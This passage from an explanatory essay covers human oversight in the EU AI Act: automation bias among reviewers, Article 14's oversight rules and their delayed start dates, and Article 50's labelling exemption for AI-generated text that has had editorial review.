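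In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The bias is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They point out that the provider, which develops the system, must enable overseers to be aware of this bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on how that organisation arranges the work. The Act separately requires users of high-risk systems to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right answer.

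Making reviewers aware of the risk of over-reliance is a modest aim, since warnings did not prevent over-reliance in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give a regulator firmer evidence of how well they catch mistakes, because the right answers are known in advance.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks are important, given how little a partner helped in the flight simulator. But the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

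None of Article 14 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives these dates:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 14, for high-risk uses such as education and asylum | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 50, on labelling AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 50(2), on machine-readable marks, for generators already on the market before August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

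High-risk systems already in use when Article 14 takes effect generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Laux and Ruschemeier had hoped these standards would refer to current research on automation bias. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

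Article 50 of the EU AI Act affects newsrooms more directly. An organisation that publishes text written or altered by AI to inform people about matters of public interest must label it. The text does not need a label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption does not cover AI-generated images, audio or video that could pass as real.

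In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) explains that the exemption applies only if people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Merely signing the text, correcting its grammar, having an editorial policy or giving cursory approval is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies. Breaking the labelling rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

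The guidelines therefore exclude the most obvious forms of nominal oversight. But their criteria still cover how people carry out the review, not how many errors it would catch. An editor could read an AI-written article carefully, accept the AI's sources, miss a false claim and still qualify for the exemption, so the article would appear without a label.
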